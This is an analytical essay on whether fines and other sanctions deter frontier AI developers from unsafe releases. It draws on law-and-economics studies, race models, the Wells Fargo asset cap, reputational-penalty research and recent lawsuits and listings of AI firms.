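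SpaceX listed the EU AI Act and the California and New York frontier AI laws among the regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive AI images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

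These warnings give more space to government intervention, lost markets and damaged reputations than to the size of any fine. But risk disclosures are weak evidence of whether fines worry the companies. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from investors who might later sue over a danger it had not mentioned, so they include remote risks along with likely ones. Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some parts that matter. When lawyers name a statute, they presumably think it could affect the business, but this does not show that anyone delayed a release because of it.

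If a company didn't mention a fine, that would be even weaker evidence, because companies have to disclose only what could matter to an investor. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. It says little about them because its purpose is to warn investors about their own losses. Internal launch plans that compare a delay with a fine would be much better evidence of whether companies treat fines as a price, but such plans rarely become public except through court cases.

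Developers' public positions are also hard to interpret. In endorsing California's SB 53, Anthropic wrote that its requirements would formalise practices that many frontier developers already followed. If so, the law's fines would have changed little about how those developers behaved. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company has also proposed government power to block such deployments, and penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. A company would probably not ask for such penalties if it expected to pay them regularly, but it might if it expected its rivals to pay them.

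### Reaching the people who decide

If fines fail because they don't reach the people who make the decisions, one remedy is the clawback, which makes executives return pay they have already received. Companies listed on American exchanges must already recover some executive bonuses when they correct serious errors in their accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq and would come under this rule if it lists. The rule does not cover safety violations, but lawmakers or boards could write a similar one that does.

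A clawback that only recovers the bonus is a weak deterrent. In the example, a 20% chance of losing the $500,000 bonus costs the executive $100,000 on average, so an early release is still worth $380,000. The executive would wait only if a fine would cost them more than about $2.4 million in personal pay. A company could put that much at risk by holding back several years' worth of shares.

The evidence on clawbacks comes from accounting. In *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks had fewer accounting corrections afterwards. In a 2015 study of such policies, they found that managers relied less on accounting adjustments to reach earnings targets and more on operating decisions, such as cutting research. Executives who could lose pay for breaking a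 safety framework might likewise respond by writing a looser framework.

Personal liability goes further, because an executive can lose more than the pay from one launch. A current example is the suit Florida filed on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct, and alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT, and the company had no immediate comment.

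Florida brought the case under consumer-protection and common law, not a frontier AI statute. It is seeking damages, the surrender of profits, a court order to stop the conduct, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the Florida act, a violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so an executive gains little by avoiding bad news. The total penalty depends on how many violations the court counts. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion, though it might count far fewer.

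Even if Florida wins, Altman might not bear the cost. OpenAI's companies are incorporated in Delaware, which lets a company reimburse executives who acted in good faith, and large companies usually buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. Both arrangements shift the cost back towards shareholders. But neither can transfer a prison sentence, and Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading a mass shooter's chats with ChatGPT, according to the attorney general's statement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

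Some of the clearest evidence that personal liability deters comes from nineteenth-century banking. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws had reduced how much a banker's household could lose if the bank failed, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

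Personal liability may deter AI executives less than bankers. Bankers expect some loans to go bad, whereas an AI executive may think a disaster, and a successful lawsuit afterwards, too unlikely to worry about. Heavy personal liability could also discourage careful people from taking jobs with responsibility for safety. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not test personal liability, because they fine the developer and not its executives.

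## The view that no fine can be large enough

The critics in the last section worry that fines do not reach the people who decide on a release. A more pessimistic group thinks fines would fail to deter even if they did, because no company could pay a large enough one. This group has three arguments, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

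A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Such a person takes up dangerous activities that are not worth the risk and takes too little care while doing them. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

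In general, a company ignores any harm beyond what it is worth, because it can't lose more than that. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, so the expected harm from the release is $16 billion. The developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, about 3% of the expected harm. If an early release would earn it $1 billion, it goes ahead. It would also reject a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk, because the safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $8 billion but the company's own expected loss by only $250 million.

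The limit on what a fine can take is probably lower than V. Much of a developer's market value comes from investors' expectations of future profits, which could vanish after a disaster. If the disaster alone would ruin the company, a fine would add nothing to its losses.

After some catastrophes, no one could collect a fine. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%. For that part of the risk, the expected penalty is zero, however large a fine the law sets. A developer's executives have a strong reason for caution with or without a fine, because they would die in such an event too.

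### The deterrence trap

The law professor John Coffee showed that a company may be unable to pay a large enough fine even when no catastrophe is involved. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of being caught. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. He thought it was especially likely to arise with safety and environmental offences, because a single company can keep them secret, whereas a price-fixing conspiracy usually involves dozens of people at several companies.

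The largest frontier developers are far from this limit in ordinary cases. A developer worth $500 billion could pay the fine of just over $2 billion needed to deter the $200 million early release in the earlier example. The necessary fine would exceed the company's value only if the chance of having to pay it fell below 0.04%. A much smaller developer, just above the revenue threshold in the state laws, could reach the limit far sooner.

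Coffee also doubted that courts would impose such fines on companies that could pay them. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine first, and creditors' claims become riskier. If the fine is severe, the company may lay off workers who had no part in the offence, or raise its prices. Judges and prosecutors know this and hold back. The United States had bailed out Chrysler to save jobs, and Coffee thought it would be inconsistent to punish Ford over its Pinto car with penalties that closed plants. AI developers may benefit from the same reluctance, since other businesses depend on their models and governments may want a national developer to stay solvent. A developer that expects leniency will decide whether to deploy a system based on the fine it expects rather than the maximum.

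Very large penalties also pressure innocent companies. After a 1978 indictment for fixing the price of cardboard containers, most of the accused companies settled private lawsuits, for an estimated $310 million in total. Two of the largest pleaded not guilty in the criminal case and were acquitted. Coffee suspected that only the biggest companies could afford to fight.

His remedy was the equity fine, which a company pays in new shares. A company with nine million shares would issue another million to a fund for crime victims, giving the fund a tenth of the company. No cash leaves the business, so it has little reason to cut jobs. Existing shareholders bear the loss, and managers' stock options fall in value. A hostile bidder could also buy the fund's shares as a step towards a takeover, which managers dread.

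Equity fines suit AI developers whose market value is many times the cash they hold. But the threat of a takeover would matter little at Anthropic, because its founders control most of the general votes. An equity fine raises the maximum penalty from the company's cash to its whole value. This eases the deterrence trap but does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because the company still cannot pay more than it is worth.

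### Racing for a prize

The third argument is that if the first developer to reach some capability wins most of the market, releasing early could be worth more than any fine a government could collect, because G then includes a better chance of winning that market.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a contest between three developers. The chance that the first of them wins the prize is

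q₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

Here T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the months each developer takes to reach the final capability, and κ sets how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer that arrives a year before both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the $500 billion developer's value could consist of a one-in-three chance of winning it, worth $333 billion, and $167 billion of other business.

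| Head start | Chance of winning | Gain from the head start | Fine needed if the chance of paying is 10% | Chance of paying below which no fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 37% | $34 billion | over $340 billion | 6% |
| One year | 55% | $218 billion | over $2.2 trillion | 30% |

The last column assumes that a fine can take everything the company owns, including its improved chance at the prize. Even then, a developer that expects a year's head start and a 10% chance of punishment will go ahead. These figures depend heavily on κ, which Gan chose to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of development. If arriving early mattered half as much, the gains would be roughly half as large.

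Gan mainly compares racing with a common rule that sets one pace for everyone. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the incentives and are not predictions.

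In the model's race, each developer takes into account only a third of the danger that its own research creates. An ideal harm-based fine would make each developer account for all of that danger, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance would fall to 12%. The model includes only losses to the developers themselves, so a fine that also covered harm to the public could reduce the risk further, as long as the developers could pay it.

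In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects the race to continue because each developer still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race accept large risks to themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. They often chose the unsafe one, even in the version where the risk to themselves was highest. Volunteers in a game have much less to lose than a company does, but the result casts some doubt on the assumption that a large enough expected loss will stop a competitor.

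Competition can sometimes increase safety. In Tsoy's economic model of AI suppliers, described earlier, competition among the businesses that use an AI system generally raises investment in safety, because those businesses pay for the accidents it causes. The pessimists' argument applies when competition rewards developers for being early and outsiders bear most of the harm.

### What happens when a model punishes unsafe developers

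Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add punishment to a model of a race in which two developers compete over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step per round, while an unsafe one skips them and advances s steps. The winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

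If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any punishment.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe.
- Below 33%, unsafe development gives the better result for the group as well.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this also slows the safe developers somewhat. This punishment makes unsafe development less common in the middle range, and works best when it slows the rival a lot. In the lowest range, very effective punishment is harmful because it suppresses fast development that would have been worth the risk.

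A variant of the model adds a penalty closer to a fine, in which an unsafe developer is sometimes caught and loses everything it earned in that round. This penalty comes from an earlier version of the model, *To regulate or not* (2019), where it represents a simple form of regulation. Adding it did not change the results. In the main example, the developers share an income of 4 in each round and compete for a prize of 10,000, so losing a round's income hardly matters, while losing speed can cost a developer the prize. A penalty that delays a racing developer by months may therefore deter it when a penalty based on current revenue does not. The model differs greatly from the real industry, because rivals impose the punishment and the developers belong to a large population that learns by imitation.

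*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) contains a different formal result, about rules that companies fully obey. Its game has a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of this game, if a minimum applies only to the specialist and is slightly below the safety level the product would have without regulation, it always makes the final product less safe.

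In their numerical example, safety without regulation is 0.50, with each company contributing 0.25 if they split the revenue equally. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference, and safety falls to 0.49. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more. Each would have liked to invest more if it could have relied on the other to do the same.

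Laufer and colleagues show that even a fully enforced rule can fail if it is weak and applies to the wrong company. They do not describe a race, and because they assume penalties strict enough to secure compliance, their result does not show that fines are too small. The state frontier laws put their duties on the general-purpose developer, so they do not create this problem.

### Fining the risk instead of the harm

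Defenders of fines can answer much of the pessimists' case by proposing that regulators fine developers for taking a risk, before any harm occurs. To deter the developer, such a fine has to exceed only g / p, the gain from taking the risk divided by the chance of having to pay, so its minimum size does not depend on how large the possible catastrophe is.

In the pandemic example, the developer gained $1 billion from releasing early. If audits gave the regulator a one in four chance of catching and fining the developer, a fine just over $4 billion, less than 1% of the developer's value, would deter the release.

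Shavell's analysis supports this reply. When injurers must pay for all the harm they cause, the care they take rises gradually with their assets. But if they owe nothing as long as they meet a standard of care, they meet it in full even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the possible harm, because doing so frees them from all liability. A fine for breaking a clear safety rule gives developers the same incentive to comply.

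The reply works when the law forbids the risky release, the regulator has a fair chance of proving the violation, and the gain is an ordinary commercial one. A few months of extra sales might be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a large developer could pay several times that. Under those conditions, the judgment-proof problem doesn't prevent deterrence, though victims would still not be fully compensated. The state laws don't meet the first condition whenever a developer's own framework permits the release.

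A race can defeat this reply because it raises g, the developer's gain from breaking the rule. If a two-month head start is worth $34 billion and the developer has a one in four chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed $136 billion to deter it. The developer could pay that, but it is hard to imagine a court imposing it for a skipped test. For a year's head start, the required fine would be $870 billion, more than everything the company owned. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because a developer that wins the market can use what it earns there to pay a fine three years later.

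Fining every developer would not remove this temptation. In Gan's model, a month's head start improves a developer's odds by the same amount however fast its rivals are, so each developer would still gain by breaking a rule that applied to all of them. But people who cut corners mainly because they fear falling behind might behave better if they trusted the rule to hold their rivals back.

### Insurance, shared liability and bounties

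Several proposals try to raise the amount a developer stands to lose. The oldest is compulsory insurance. Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on the $70,000 they could not have paid anyway.

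*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses a numerical example to show that insurance encourages care only if the premium reflects that care. In the example, a person with $100,000 in assets might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover, the same reduction lowers their premium by $500 if the insurer can observe it. If the insurer cannot, the person has less reason to be careful than they would without insurance.

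An insurer can check whether a developer ran its safety tests and hired outside auditors, but it would have much more trouble judging how far a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Compulsory insurance would therefore encourage visible precautions more than good judgement. Shavell finds that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may be better when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, but no developer could hold enough to cover a $16 trillion loss.

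Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. He bases this on the guaranty associations that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Five developers worth $500 billion each could together pay $2.5 trillion, or about 16% of the damages from the $16 trillion disaster, compared with 3% for one alone.

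Friedman expects developers to monitor each other once they share liability, and perhaps to agree on common safety practices and audits. This cooperation might require an antitrust exemption. One objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if others will pay for the resulting harm. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others would pay nothing until the responsible company had exhausted its own resources.

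The scheme adds no further penalty for a developer that would already lose everything in a disaster it caused. It only increases what that developer stands to lose from disasters caused by other companies, so the benefit depends on whether rivals can inspect and pressure one another. Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These reflect a company's size more than its caution, so a cautious developer might pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

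Fine-insured bounties, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, combine insurance with a higher chance of detection. The law would set a fine for each violation, award it to whoever proves the violation, and require every developer to hold insurance that covers it. An engineer who knew that a colleague had skipped a required test could earn a large sum by proving it, and the insurer would want to inspect the developer before covering it. Because violators would be more likely to pay, smaller fines could deter them.

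Large bounties would also tempt people to fabricate evidence, or to let a violation happen so that they could report it. And bounties work only for violations that an outsider can prove. A bounty hunter could show that a developer never ran a test it had promised, but could hardly prove that the developer's overall judgement of a risk was too optimistic.

### Stopping the activity

The other remedies restrict what a company may do. A developer ordered to stop selling a model loses revenue and time for as long as the order lasts, and nobody has to collect any money. In Gan's contest, a developer level with two rivals has a 33% chance of winning, which would drop to 17% if it fell a year behind. With a $1 trillion prize, that would reduce its expected winnings by about $164 billion. By comparison, the maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million.

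The American bank Wells Fargo received both fines and a limit on its growth. In September 2016, after a scandal over its sales practices, it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and $5 million to customers, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025). It later made larger payments over various kinds of misconduct, including $1 billion in 2018 and $3 billion in 2020. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve also barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements.

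The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. The bank's shares surged, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), so investors evidently thought the cap had been expensive. If, for example, the bank would otherwise have added $200 billion in assets and earned 1% a year on them, the cap cost it $2 billion a year, more than ten times the 2016 penalties. Paying a fine settled the matter, whereas the cap kept costing the bank money until it met the conditions.

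Wells Fargo faced the fines and the asset cap at the same time, along with other regulatory orders, so the case does not prove that the cap did what the fines could not. The bank also reformed slowly. When the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026, it said that the work had "spanned nearly a decade". Regulators of frontier AI may not have that much time. The Federal Reserve also supervised Wells Fargo continuously and could judge its progress, while the state attorneys general who enforce the frontier laws have no comparable role.

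Restricting one AI developer has a further drawback, because its rivals gain whatever it loses. Gan finds that restraint by a single developer reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. One such rule would require approval before release, so that no developer could sell a new model until a regulator had accepted the evidence that it was safe, as already happens with new medicines. An unapproved release would be public, so the regulator would almost certainly detect it and could order the developer to withdraw the model at once.

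Shavell saw the same merit and the same weakness in making safety rules a precondition for an activity. The weakness is that the regulator has to know what to require. Friedman adds that developers generally understand the technology better than regulators do. An approval system could reject useful models or accept dangerous ones. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent some of the danger. Gan assumes that half of the hazard at full speed comes from training stronger models, so an approval rule would have to cover training and internal use to reduce that half.

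## The view that the fine matters less than what comes with it

A fine usually comes at the end of a long process. Before a state attorney general can collect $1 million from a developer, investigators have to obtain documents, question engineers and executives, and set out their findings in a public complaint. The case may also end in a court order or put an outside monitor inside the company. People who hold this view think the process and these other outcomes deter developers far more than the payment does, so a modest fine can be enough. In the earlier inequality, G > p × F + L, they expect L, the developer's other losses, to provide most of the deterrence.

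An investigation takes up executives' time, sometimes for years, and can uncover documents that customers, shareholders and other states then use in their own lawsuits. A court order makes the next violation riskier because a judge can punish the company for contempt. A record of past violations can make the next penalty heavier, as it does in New York and Illinois.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained how light and heavy sanctions can support each other. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most cases should begin and end there. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up a level when a company refuses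 to cooperate, and moves back down when the company complies.

Starting with persuasion lets a regulator save money for dealing with companies that need more than that. It also avoids antagonising managers who were willing to comply and might otherwise start looking for loopholes. But persuasion works on reluctant companies only because they can see what will happen if they refuse. Regulators also need penalties between persuasion and closure, because companies know that a regulator that can only close them down will almost never do so over a late report.

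On this view, a fine of $1 million is mainly a warning that a harsher penalty could follow if the developer changes nothing. Its effect therefore depends on whether a harsher penalty is available. The European Commission can escalate in several steps, from requests for information to restrictions on a model. The state AI laws have no penalty harsher than their capped fines, so an attorney general who wants to go further has to use another law, such as the consumer-protection act that Florida is using against OpenAI.

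Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation," in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the government punishes violations. The state AI laws resemble this, except that developers do not need approval for their safety frameworks. A regulator with the power to approve frameworks could send back a vague one before it caused any trouble.

The pyramid suits a factory that an inspector visits every year better than it suits a frontier developer. Moving up the levels takes time, and a developer's next model may be far more dangerous than its last. A regulator that began with persuasion could still be trying to persuade the developer months after the model went on sale.

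### What share prices reveal

Economists have tried to measure what companies lose beyond their legal penalties. They estimate how much value a company's shares lose relative to the rest of the market on the days when news of its misconduct comes out, then subtract fines, damages and other losses they can identify. The remainder, called the reputational penalty, reflects investors' expectation that customers will buy less and that lenders and suppliers will demand better terms.

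Companies caught publishing false accounts suffer some of the largest losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that American federal authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Authorities or courts imposed fines or civil settlements on only 231, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million across all 585. In the 384 cases with full data, shares lost an average of 38% of their value. About a quarter of that loss corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% reflected expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining two-thirds was the reputational penalty, which was more than seven times the legal penalties.

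An estimate made by subtraction can include losses caused by other bad news, which is a concern here because about a third of these companies filed for bankruptcy during the study period. Karpoff and colleagues tried to limit the problem by counting only the days with specific news about each case.

Their results also suggest that much of the damage did not depend on a penalty. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day trouble first emerged, often through the company's own admission of an accounting irregularity, and by about 5% when the authorities announced how a case had been resolved. A regulator therefore adds most to the damage when it uncovers something that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

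In Britain, the regulator's announcement was often the first public news of an investigation, because the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept investigations secret until they had settled on a penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) began with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, had not visibly leaked, stated the full cost and did not coincide with other company news.

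Over the three days around an announcement, shares fell by an average of 1.68%, while fines and compensation came to 0.27% of the company's value. The remaining 1.41% is about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation combined. In 2009, *The Times* compared these fines to a quarterly phone bill, which would have been fair if the fine had been the only cost.

The amount a company had to pay did not predict its reputational loss, so a small fine could come with a large loss. The loss did vary with whom the company had wronged. In 26 cases, the company had mistreated its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or holding back news from the market. In the other 14, the harm fell on outsiders, for example because a bank had weak controls against money laundering. Only the first group suffered a measurable reputational loss.

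Forty cases is a small sample, and 29 of them involved financial companies, which depend heavily on trust. Armour and colleagues also cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith's large study of corporate lawsuits, which found smaller losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

Pollution offers a larger test of harm to outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be reputational. A summary by the investment manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental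 violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

| Misconduct | Who was wronged | Legal penalties, share of company value | Reputational loss, share of company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States | Investors | 3% | 25% |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Customers or investors | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Outsiders | 0.2% | None detected |
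| Environmental violations, United States | Mostly outsiders | 2.3% | None detected |

Customers probably react out of self-interest. If they learn that a bank sold bad policies, they have reason to fear that it will cheat them too, so they leave or demand better terms. They have less reason to do so if the bank handled a criminal's money, because their own accounts are as safe as before.

The polluters' losses also rose with the size of the fine, unlike those of the British companies. When a company harms outsiders, then, the fine seems to account for most of its losses, and the view that the fine hardly matters looks wrong. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors.

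### Which AI violations would be costly

Suppose a developer tells hospitals that it has tested its model for leaks of patient records, and investigators find that it never ran the tests. The hospitals were deceived about something they care about, so they have good reason to look for another supplier. Now suppose the developer instead skipped a promised test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The hospitals' product works as well as before. If customers react as these studies suggest, the first violation could be very expensive, while the second might cost the developer little beyond the fine.

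The difference could decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose investors value the developer with $10 billion in turnover at $200 billion. It gains $40 million by releasing two months early and faces at most $3 million in state fines for a first violation. If exposure would cost it 2.3% of its value, as in the British cases involving customers or investors, it would lose about $4.6 billion and should wait unless it thinks the chance of exposure is below about 0.9%. If exposure would cost it only the fine, it would release early even if it were certain to be caught.

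The British percentage is probably too high for a company of this size, since Armour and colleagues found some evidence that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value. But a loss a tenth as large would still make the developer wait if the chance of exposure were above about 9%.

A developer that breaks its own safety framework can wrong its customers and shareholders as well as the public, because a business may have read the framework before signing a contract and shareholders may have relied on it too. Customers may also wonder what else the developer neglected. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* that an offence damages a company's reputation when it leads the people who deal with the company to expect harm or poor management in future. A skipped weapons test could create that expectation if it exposed managers who routinely overruled their safety staff. The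 effect would be weaker if skipping the test looked like a single decision about a remote danger.

The state laws cap fines for deception and for broken safety commitments at the same amount. If customers and investors punish deception more than danger to the public, a higher cap would be most useful for breaches that endanger the public without deceiving customers or investors.

### Convictions and settlements

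Some legal scholars want prosecutors to use fewer deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) because they think a company that avoids a conviction also avoids the stigma. Alexander and Arlen disagree, based on reasoning about what each kind of settlement reveals, with no new statistical estimate. They argue that a guilty plea and a DPA can contain the same admissions, fine and required reforms, so a customer deciding whether to trust the company learns nothing extra from a guilty plea unless the choice of a plea points to some hidden problem.

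They doubt that companies that plead guilty pose a greater future risk than those that sign deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). Prosecutors choose between the two partly for reasons unrelated to future risk, such as the wider consequences of a conviction. Managers could in theory let the company plead guilty in return for protecting themselves, which would be a bad sign, but prosecutors are told to pursue individuals, and independent directors often oversee such cases. A convicted company can also lose its government contracts, but agencies can often exempt it, or exclude a company that signed a DPA.

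The argument holds only if the two settlements are otherwise the same. If companies that sign deferred prosecution agreements also negotiate vaguer admissions, the critics could be right in practice.

The same reasoning applies to a civil settlement, the more likely outcome under the state AI laws. If a developer pays $1 million and admits nothing, its customers have little to react to. The same fine could hurt the developer far more if the attorney general also insisted on a detailed account of which tests the developer skipped and who there approved skipping them.

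### Publicity as a warning to others

Publicity can also change the behaviour of companies that nobody has accused. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violations, generally when the penalty exceeded a regional cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had probably behaved similarly, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could use the cutoff to isolate the effect of the publicity.

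After OSHA issued a press release about a fine, other workplaces nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. The penalties were small, so this is some of the best evidence that a modest fine can deter when people hear about it.

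The effect seems to have come through workers. Employers improved where unions were strong but not where unions were weak. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and employers act early to avoid a confrontation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, and the extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries. Tips rose more when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme and in counties with stronger protection for employees.

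AI researchers have bargaining power even without a union, because rival developers want to hire them. But violations of OSHA rules endangered the workers who complained, whereas a reckless AI release mostly endangers other people. Many AI employees also own shares in their company, so they would lose money if they exposed it.

Publicity can still work when the victims are outsiders. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* studies an Ohio programme that made facilities put up signs wherever they discharged waste into water. Violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8%, compared with what would have happened without the signs. A sign shows people nearby which facility to complain about. The people exposed to a dangerous model are scattered around the world and may never hear of the violation, so they would probably put less pressure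 on its developer.

### Objections

The common objection that private companies have no share price to fall is much weaker after this year's listings. Anthropic began trading on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta were already listed. Private companies can also lose customers and pay more for capital, although these losses are harder for outsiders to measure.

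Even if a developer is publicly listed, a fall in its share price may not influence the people who decide on a release. If Anthropic's value fell by 1%, its shareholders would lose $15 billion, or 15,000 times California's maximum fine. But technology shares can move that much on an ordinary day, so executives may never learn how much value a violation wiped out. Anthropic's founders would also keep their jobs because they have voting control. A scandal over one model might barely affect the value of Google's parent company or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

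A more serious objection is that buyers may not have a better alternative. Alexander and Arlen point out that customers can impose a reputational penalty only if they have enough market power to change their terms. Only a few companies make the most capable models. If a developer's rivals have similar safety records, or its model is clearly the best at a customer's main task, the customer may complain but still renew the contract. Reputational penalties therefore threaten a developer with a large lead less than one whose customers can switch to a close substitute.

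Bad publicity about danger can even help sales. Buyers who read that a developer released a model that can break into corporate networks also learn that the model is unusually good at computer security work. An attorney general could reduce this effect by saying less about what the model can do and more about the promise the developer broke, since customers have little reason to admire a false statement or a skipped test.

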